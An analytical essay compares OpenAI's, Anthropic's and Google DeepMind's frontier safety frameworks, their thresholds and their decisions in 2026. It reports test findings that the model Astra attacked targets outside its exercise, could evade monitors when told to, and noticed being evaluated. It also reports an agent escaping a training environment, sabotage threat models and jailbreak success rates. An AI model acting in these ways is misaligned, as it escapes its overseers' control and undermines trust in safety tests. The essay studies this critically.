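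The wording gives OpenAI a possible defence. The requirement to halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and until 1 September the company had concluded only that it could not rule out that Astra had done so. If OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, version 2 requires additional safeguards during development but does not explicitly require a halt. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it had introduced stronger isolation and encryption, and alignment tests that Astra had to pass before employees could use it widely. If those measures met a Critical standard, OpenAI had already satisfied the condition for resuming work when the requirement to halt took effect.

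On that reading, the rule might never stop a company that delays confirming a rating until its safeguards are ready. There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed the rating for this reason, and it restricted work on Astra more than three weeks earlier. But it restarted a large training run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, so the formal rating did not determine when the most ambitious training stopped or resumed.

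It is also hard to tell whether the safeguards met a Critical standard, because OpenAI did not publish a detailed one. In the appendix to version 2, OpenAI describes security controls and gives examples of safeguards for High models only. It released Astra without the update it had planned.

The closest substitute is a short passage in *Path to Astra*, where OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems or carrying out complete attacks on them. The safeguards must also "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions that the model takes without authorisation. These aims are sensible, but OpenAI did not specify how many attempts the safeguards must stop or how quickly they must act. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman complained that version 2 states no level of assurance,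 and the same complaint applies here.

Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had already accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's framework required for a model with High cyber capabilities. OpenAI disputed the group's interpretation of the framework's wording. The disagreement mattered legally because California now requires large AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

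OpenAI maintains that its conduct with Astra was consistent with its rules. Six days after the release, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would "slow or stop" work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. He said that the framework required this and that OpenAI had done it before. He also called for shared standards on when development should stop, and acknowledged that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks.

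### Who judged the safeguards, and on what evidence

OpenAI assessed its own safeguards, with the Safety Advisory Group making a recommendation and the company's leadership deciding that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The group and the leadership both relied on an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI published a summary of the report without details that might help attackers. Outside organisations contributed test results, but the system card does not describe any role for them in the final decision.

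In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI used prompts meant to defeat its earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so the result wasn't only due to training on the same attacks.

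Astra still complied with about one request in twelve. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI ran the test without the additional systems its products use to screen requests and block harmful answers. The figure is therefore a better measure of how much Astra's refusals improved than of the risk that remains after release.

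Tests that included those systems were more reassuring. Four private companies looked for jailbreaks that overcame the safeguards and left the model capable enough to be dangerous, and none found one. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new techniques that got the model to help with exploits. OpenAI added countermeasures and acknowledged that any model of this kind probably has some jailbreaks.

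OpenAI also restricted who could use the most dangerous abilities. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* noted that the standard release refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, while a small group of testers received access first. OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. In one test, Astra was asked to create programs that demonstrate security flaws, and it completed 2.4% of the requests under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Defenders need such programs to confirm that a flaw is serious, but attackers can use them too. Much of the protection therefore depends on OpenAI vetting its users well and keeping their accounts secure. OpenAI lists compromised accounts among the threats it considered.

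Refusals and restricted access offer less protection against Astra attacking a system on its own initiative. OpenAI's tests suggested that such attacks had become less likely. In simulations of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged 34 times for serious misaligned behaviour, compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The UK government's AI Security Institute got more worrying results when it gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access. The institute could not tell how much of this behavior was due to Astra suspecting that the targets were simulated.

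Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a related problem in its main tests, where Astra's written reasoning referred to being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the model's effort level. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

OpenAI acknowledged several of these weaknesses. Its *Safety overview* (2026) warned that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to clarify that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that Astra would be reliable elsewhere.

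Most of this evidence compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to help an attacker or break rules, but it is much better at cyberattacks, so a failure could do more damage. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of the combined effect, so it remains unclear whether Astra poses less risk overall.

### What severe harm meant in the decision

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". But in its published threat model for Astra's cyber abilities, OpenAI did not use version 2's figures of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It described three catastrophic scenarios:

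- a self-spreading attack on widely used software
- the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure
- a major intrusion into the international financial system with "multibillion-dollar consequences"

The financial scenario might not count as severe harm under version 2. A loss of $5 billion, for example, would fall far short of that version's figure, though it would exceed the $1 billion figure in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The infrastructure scenario could kill people, for example by cutting off power to hospitals, but OpenAI did not estimate how many.

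For each scenario, OpenAI examined whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time, cost or effort that an attacker needs. This assesses how the model might change the number of attempts and their chance of success. OpenAI did not publish a probability for any scenario, with or without safeguards, or the highest probability it would accept. Outsiders can therefore check many of the test results, but not whether those results justify the word "sufficiently".

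The cyber threat model does not mention extinction, which is understandable because it is difficult to see how a cyberattack alone could kill everyone. The more plausible routes involve a further event, such as a war. When OpenAI explained the Critical cyber threshold in 2025, it warned that one actor might cause a catastrophe by hacking "military or industrial systems, or OpenAI infrastructure". The three scenarios for Astra include industrial systems but do not name military ones.

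OpenAI separately considered whether Astra might evade safety controls or gain unauthorised access on its own. Such behaviour could be part of a wider loss of control, but OpenAI assessed it as a source of cyber harm and did not discuss what might happen if people could not regain control.

Astra remained below Critical in the two categories more directly linked to extinction scenarios. OpenAI rated it High in biology and chemistry after it fell short of the indicative thresholds on all four current tests for Critical biological capability. In AI self-improvement, it did not reach High. It solved 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, some of which had taken experienced researchers days to fix, but OpenAI considered this too few for a High rating.

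The company therefore did not have to decide whether its safeguards were good enough for a model that could help create a new pathogen or fully automate AI research.

### The planned rewrite and the proposal for shared limits

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a revision of its Preparedness Framework, intended to bring together safeguards for training and deployment and to reflect the abilities of future models and the environments in which they work. OpenAI also said it intended to involve external organisations. According to Axios, the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that it had once only imagined.

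OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by the start of December 2026. Version 2 is therefore still OpenAI's public statement of what it will do when a model becomes Critical, even though its practices now go beyond what that document describes.

On 30 November, OpenAI made a broader proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) can surpass humans. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

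Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. This commitment is closer to the idea of existential risk than anything in version 2, because permanently losing that control would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

They argued that rival companies must follow the same rules because a cautious company could otherwise fall behind. As an example of how caution can set a company back, they cited September, when OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped a training environment.

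They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text and is lower for better predictors. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores the week before.

A common measure would make companies easier to compare, but perplexity is only indirectly related to danger. OpenAI rated Astra Critical because of what it could do to real software. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at cybersecurity tasks without making it much better at predicting text, so a limit based on perplexity might miss some dangerous progress.

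Constantin observed that the proposal also does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It suggests only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and it leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the proposal, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little unfair, because the proposal would make further progress conditional on safeguards. But until companies agree on a first threshold and on someone to enforce it, the proposal does not require any of them to stop.

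## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its mention of existential threats

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions existential threats in a footnote explaining the term "catastrophic risk". The term covers the gravest harms that advanced AI might cause, and Anthropic gives "existential threats" and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. This version took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

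The footnote uses the term "in its plain meaning" rather than adopting any law's definition, and it gives no number of deaths or sum of money. The first version of the policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of the devastation Anthropic had in mind. OpenAI chose almost the same figures for version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI has since removed its 2023 mention of existential risk, while Anthropic has dropped its figures and now mentions existential threats.

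A definition without figures keeps attention on the largest disasters, but nobody outside the company can tell how severe a disaster must be to meet it. A chemical attack that killed 5,000 people would not threaten humanity's existence and would probably not destabilise the world. Yet Anthropic's first capability threshold covers weapons that could do roughly that much damage, so the company evidently counts some much smaller disasters as catastrophic too.

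Anthropic must also use California's legal definition, which sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It handles such definitions in separate documents. One is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic (2026) named as part of its response to new laws on frontier AI when it announced version 3.0 of its policy. Like OpenAI, Anthropic therefore has one document for the law and another for the risks it considers most serious.

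Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, thinks the compliance document is the weaker of the two. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Calvin complained the document has no binding provisions on internal deployments, where Anthropic's own staff use the models. Such provisions would matter most for loss of control, since a misaligned model could do damage inside the company before its release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility.

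### The four capability thresholds

| Threshold | What the AI system could do | Harm, as Anthropic describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Stand in for the world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |
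| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage, using its access to sensitive assets and people's reliance on it | Irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Threats to international security, or rapid disruption of the global balance of power |

The first threshold is the least likely to involve extinction. Known pathogens and chemical agents have killed very large numbers of people, but none has come close to killing everyone.

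Novel weapons are different because an engineered pathogen is one of the standard extinction scenarios. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhD graduates. With only the AI models of 2023, the team would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist from the weapon's design to its release. An earlier wording referred to damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, but in May 2026 Anthropic lowered the bar to damage comparable to the pandemic's "or worse". Official counts put COVID-19 deaths at about 7 million, equal to less than 0.1% of the people now alive. Because "or worse" has no upper limit, the threshold includes a pathogen that could kill everyone, but Anthropic does not ask for stronger protection against it than against another COVID-19.

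The third threshold comes closest to describing how people might lose control of AI. For now, Anthropic is mainly concerned with systems that AI companies use in their own work. Such a system might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence that people use to judge their safety. The sabotage itself might hurt nobody, and the catastrophe might follow years later. OpenAI's criteria for its Tracked Categories fit this kind of gradual danger poorly.

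A system can cross this threshold even if it has no tendency towards sabotage, as long as it could plausibly succeed if someone directed it towards that goal, deliberately or by accident. This is the only one of the four thresholds that Anthropic words in terms of probability, but Anthropic does not define "substantially". If sabotage raised the chance of a global catastrophe from 1% to 2%, the risk would double but rise by only one percentage point, and either measure could be the relevant one.

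Automated research might lead to extinction indirectly. Anthropic includes research on energy, robotics and weapons in this threat but currently tests only for AI research, partly because faster AI progress could make all the other threats "develop very quickly".

Three of the four thresholds could therefore be steps towards extinction, but Anthropic does not mention extinction in any of them. To see the connection, a reader has to combine each threshold's description with the footnote on catastrophic risk.

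### How much faster AI research must become

A company's AI systems meet the automated-research threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve.

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose in a normal year a company trains its models with three times as much computing power as the year before, and its algorithms become three times as efficient. The combined gain is 3 × 3, or 9-fold. A doubled rate means two normal years of progress in one. Because the gains multiply, that is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

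Doubling progress therefore requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. If computing power still grew only threefold in a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. That improvement would take three years at the normal pace of threefold a year. Anthropic likewise warns that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double progress.

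OpenAI's fivefold acceleration is hard to compare exactly with Anthropic's measure because OpenAI counts model generations, but five years of progress at the rate Anthropic treats as normal would be a gain of about 59,000-fold. Anthropic would also act on a forecast, whereas OpenAI's measure detects acceleration only after it has happened.

Anthropic's test also requires progress to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the best extended period it has seen without such help. That period must span at least three model generations. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

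In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold is not met when gains from AI only offset a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if AI progress would have fallen to half its old speed without AI tools but stays at that speed with them, AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what would otherwise have happened. Anthropic reasons that the trend may still continue without accelerating. It wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build better AI systems at an increasing speed, and acknowledges that this has been hard to define.

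That is a reasonable way to identify runaway progress, but it is less suited to detecting when people no longer understand the research. AI systems could do most of a company's research, with few people able to check it, while overall progress remained steady.

### From mandatory safeguards to company plans

Before February 2026, crossing a threshold required Anthropic to introduce a particular set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft.

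Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the last version that required Anthropic either to show that a model was well below the relevant thresholds or to treat it as having crossed them and apply ASL-3. ASL-3 required safeguards that made it highly unlikely that people with realistic resources could consistently get dangerous help from the model. It also required Anthropic to protect the weights from most thieves, including criminals and terrorists, but did not cover state programmes that targeted Anthropic specifically.

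If Anthropic could not apply ASL-3 immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it had to withdraw the model and offer a less capable one, or delete the weights if the problem was their security. It also had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic expected it would rarely need the stronger restrictions.

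The highest thresholds covered models that could greatly help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, or could dramatically accelerate AI progress. These models would require ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet defined. It promised to define ASL-4 before it trained or deployed a model that needed it.

Anthropic introduced ASL-3 safeguards for some models in May 2025. On 10 February 2026, it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the next threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it said that this ability was becoming harder to rule out, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with version 3.0.

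Anthropic still calls its existing protections ASL-3, but it no longer ties future thresholds to fixed levels. For each threshold, the policy now lists the measures Anthropic plans to take itself and those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's own plans for novel biological weapons differ greatly from what it recommends for the industry. It plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more of the ways people might misuse its models, and to advise governments on the most worrying threats. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced teams would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation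 RAND.

The remaining promises to delay apply only to models that cross the automated-research threshold, and they cover two scenarios. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it must delay until its own protections are at least as good.

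A company in a close race with less careful rivals would satisfy neither condition, though that is when many people would most want a commitment to pause. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, which a company can do without a policy permitting it. In the current text, Anthropic also promises to "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the two scenarios do not cover.

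### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what every developer does, so a pause by one could make the world less safe. If one company stopped to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. The company that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

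In its February announcement, Anthropic gave three further reasons, two of them about expectations that had not been met. It had hoped that clear thresholds would persuade companies and governments to act together, but test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not use the tests to show that the models were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Governments had also been slow to act, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

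The last reason was that a single company might be unable to introduce the strictest safeguards. RAND's highest level of security is meant to stop the most important operations of the most capable state hackers, and RAND had described it as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

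The argument is easiest to accept for that last point, because a promise that a company cannot keep gives little protection. It is less clear that the solution was to drop the promise for every threshold, including those where the obstacle was cost or competition.

Whether a pause makes the world safer depends on how much Anthropic influences its rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that three developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 5.9%. If one of them quits and nothing else changes, the total falls to 4%. Staying makes the world safer only if that developer's research and example cut each rival's risk roughly in half, to about 1%. A pause of a few months would reduce its influence less than quitting for good, so the case against a short pause is weaker still. But if a pause gave careless rivals the lead and made them more dangerous,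 the total might rise.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He believes this influence is strong. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practices attracted them to Anthropic, and says that rivals almost always become more interested after a few people do this. He says the effect is stronger when Anthropic is ahead, but acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

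The policy has had some influence on other companies, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed with similar frameworks. But if companies imitate one another, they may also copy the decision to drop a commitment, and each could point to the others as a reason not to stop. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the commitment before any rival had forced it to choose.

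Version 3.4 requires less disclosure than the escape clause in METR's 2023 proposal. If Anthropic judges that the industry is imposing a high risk and partly justifies its own work by comparison with competitors, it must explain the comparison publicly and describe what it has done to warn people and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that helps choose the board) must both approve it.

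### What a Risk Report decides

Since version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic has published its overall judgements in Risk Reports, which it must issue every three to six months. It must say whether its models have crossed each threshold, estimate the residual risk for each, and explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. In ordinary cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision.

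This test differs from OpenAI's, which requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic could judge a risk significant and still continue if it considered the benefits large enough. It has not set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

The second report, from August 2026, covered February to July. According to a summary on the blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before because its models had reached the top of its best tests. It revised its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

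Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that its researchers are "very unlikely" to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. If they have missed it, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its defences would prevent catastrophic harm, so most of the reassurance comes from the first two claims. Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in both. Its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and they might recognise more often than it thinks that they are being tested.

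Words such as "low" are also hard to interpret when the possible harm includes extinction. A one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction sounds low, but it means an expected 8 million deaths, more than the official toll of COVID-19.

METR reviewed the sections on automated research in both reports. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low" in the first report, from February. METR was more favourable about the result in August, agreeing in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold, which it described as an early warning.

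METR had access to a private version of the report and other unpublished data, which makes its agreement more valuable than an outsider's reading of the public text. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. The policy requires an external review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed information that readers need to judge the report's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one.

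### Why Anthropic restricted the Mythos models

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release. The model was exceptionally good at cyberattacks, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes it as able to find more than ten thousand flaws in supposedly secure networks.

The Responsible Scaling Policy had no cybersecurity threshold that could have required Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations as a capability that needed further investigation and might later get its own threshold, and it mentioned limited access and gradual release as measures Anthropic would consider. None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 is for cyberattacks. Anthropic therefore appears to have restricted the model on a separate judgement, of the kind it has always been free to make.

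Anthropic's later models follow a similar pattern. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic said the two are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The biological safeguards match Anthropic's plan for the first two thresholds, but that plan has no equivalent to the cyber safeguards.

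OpenAI, by contrast, judged GPT-6 Astra against a threshold in its published framework. Anthropic was at least as cautious with Mythos Preview, since it did not release the model to the public. But outsiders had no published cyber threshold to check that decision against, and no rule would have prevented Anthropic from releasing the model.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found it odd that the August report left cyber risks out of its main threat models, though he understood the argument that cyberattacks alone are unlikely to cause the extreme harms in Anthropic's definition. Anthropic's behaviour partly supports him, because the company considered cyber risks serious enough to delay a valuable product.

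### The threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the automated-research threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the prospectus and found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website. The company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because an expected acceleration can meet the threshold.

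Earlier evidence had been close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators suggested an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold. News coverage, such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), presented the finding as development at about twice the speed of a year before. Doubled speed alone would not meet the threshold, because automation also has to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling.

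Anthropic acted on a forecast rather than wait for proof that might arrive too late. In its October filing, it had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had happened before. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or when it expected them, and its redactions kept METR from publishing some of the forecasts METR had seen.

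The decision did not trigger an automatic pause. Under its plan for this threshold, Anthropic aims to:

- carry out ambitious research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems
- test its models' alignment systematically
- find more jailbreaks internally than the participants in its bug bounty programmes, who receive rewards for finding them

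Anthropic had already completed one version of the last goal, for biological weapons classifiers, on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The industry recommendation for the same threshold is much stricter. A developer should be able to argue that even users backed by a leading state, or a malicious chief executive, could not use its models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

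It is unclear whether the remaining promises to delay now apply. They depend on whether Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and on what it knows about its competitors. Anthropic said in the filing it was still evaluating the implications.

On 18 November, the signatories of a public statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported their central charge, that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, were also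 among the critics, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

Anthropic's policy is weaker than it was in 2025 on what the company would do if automating AI research became too dangerous, which is the subject of the criticism. Anthropic can fairly answer that other companies are also trying to automate AI research, and that it has published information about the danger that its critics would not otherwise have had, but neither answer addresses that criticism.

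Amodei gave a fuller answer at the end of November. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, but this statement of intent includes no test for when the belief should change.

Amodei announced a slowdown at Anthropic. The company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and it may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, pointed out that the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require of every company.

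Amodei described both measures as voluntary first steps that he hopes to formalise. Version 3.4 of the policy requires neither, so Anthropic could end the wait or resume training early without changing the policy.

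## Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires stronger safeguards once a model could contribute to severe harm, but it does not define severe harm. The current version, 3.1, gives no number of deaths or sum of money, whereas OpenAI's framework refers to thousands of deaths. Google DeepMind's 20-page framework does not use the words "extinction", "existential" or "humanity", although Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

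Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its safety framework on 17 April 2026. It lists no later version on its safety page, and its model card for a September release, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), still refers to version 3.1 as the latest.

Version 3.1 also introduced a lower grade of harm, "significant", which it doesn't define either. Extinction would be severe by any definition, so the framework covers it in principle. But readers cannot tell where severe harm begins, or whether Google would require more certainty for the worst outcomes than for those that only just count as severe.

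### From a path to harm to a capability threshold

Google builds its framework around critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then looks for "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess to do so".

In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google said it looks for scenarios in which the model could plausibly give attackers meaningful help. Suppose a small group with modest funds wants to make and release a known pathogen. The group can buy equipment and find published protocols, but its experiments keep failing and nobody in it knows why. Textbook summaries would not solve this problem, but a model that could diagnose the failures might. The minimal set of capabilities would therefore include accurate troubleshooting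 for people who do not know which questions to ask. A model without that ability would fall below the level, even if it knew a lot of biology.

Google's biological threshold is similarly general. A model reaches it if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, a fixed baseline that avoids "risk creep".

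"Expected harm" normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, but the wording here leaves unclear whether that product must be severe or only the harm itself. Suppose, for illustration, that severe means at least 1,000 deaths, and that a model raises the chance of an attack that would kill 20,000 people from 1% to 2%. This adds 200 expected deaths, so the model reaches the critical capability level only if it is enough for the attack itself to be severe.

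The choice of reading matters even more for extinction. On the first reading, a model would reach the level if it raised the probability of extinction by one in 8 million, because that would add 1,000 expected deaths. No test could measure such a small change. On the second reading, extinction would count no more than an attack that killed 1,000 people. Google does not specify which reading it uses.

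If Google has identified the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm, a model should normally reach the critical level before it can cause anything worse. This offers some protection against extinction. But each area of misuse has only one critical level. OpenAI and Anthropic both have separate thresholds for known and new pathogens, whereas Google has no higher level that requires stronger protection for models that could help create an unprecedented pathogen.

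### The levels for misuse

Google has five critical capability levels. In April 2026 it added two tracked capability levels (TCLs) for significant but not severe harm. Its security recommendations follow RAND's five-level scale, to which Google added level 2+. This level supplements RAND's second level with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

| Level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
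|---|---|---|
| CBRN, tracked | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant harm | None specified |
| CBRN, critical | Help the same people enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber, critical | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation, critical (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
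| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control | None specified |
| AI research acceleration, critical | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | 3 |
| AI research automation, critical | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | 4 |

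Google gives a different reason for each level 2+ recommendation. For CBRN weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. A more capable thief could still steal the weights and publish them. For cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage. It concludes that tighter security would probably not justify hindering innovation.

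Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in version 3.0, in September 2025, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion five months earlier. Google expects this kind of harm to develop more slowly and society to be able to defend itself. For these reasons it calls for moderate security, but it still tests for the ability. It warns that this research is at an early stage and that the capability level may change substantially.

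### Human control and automated research

The tracked level for stealth and situational awareness comes closest to describing loss of human control. A model reaches this level if it can use relevant details of its deployment and get around basic oversight to the point where, "absent additional mitigations, we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

This test is cautious because it is met if Google cannot rule out that the model would undermine human control. The consequences are milder than at a critical level, and Google does not have to produce the formal safety argument required there. It must periodically assess the risk from misalignment, including when its own staff use the model for sensitive work. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought. It may also accept the risk if it judges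 the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

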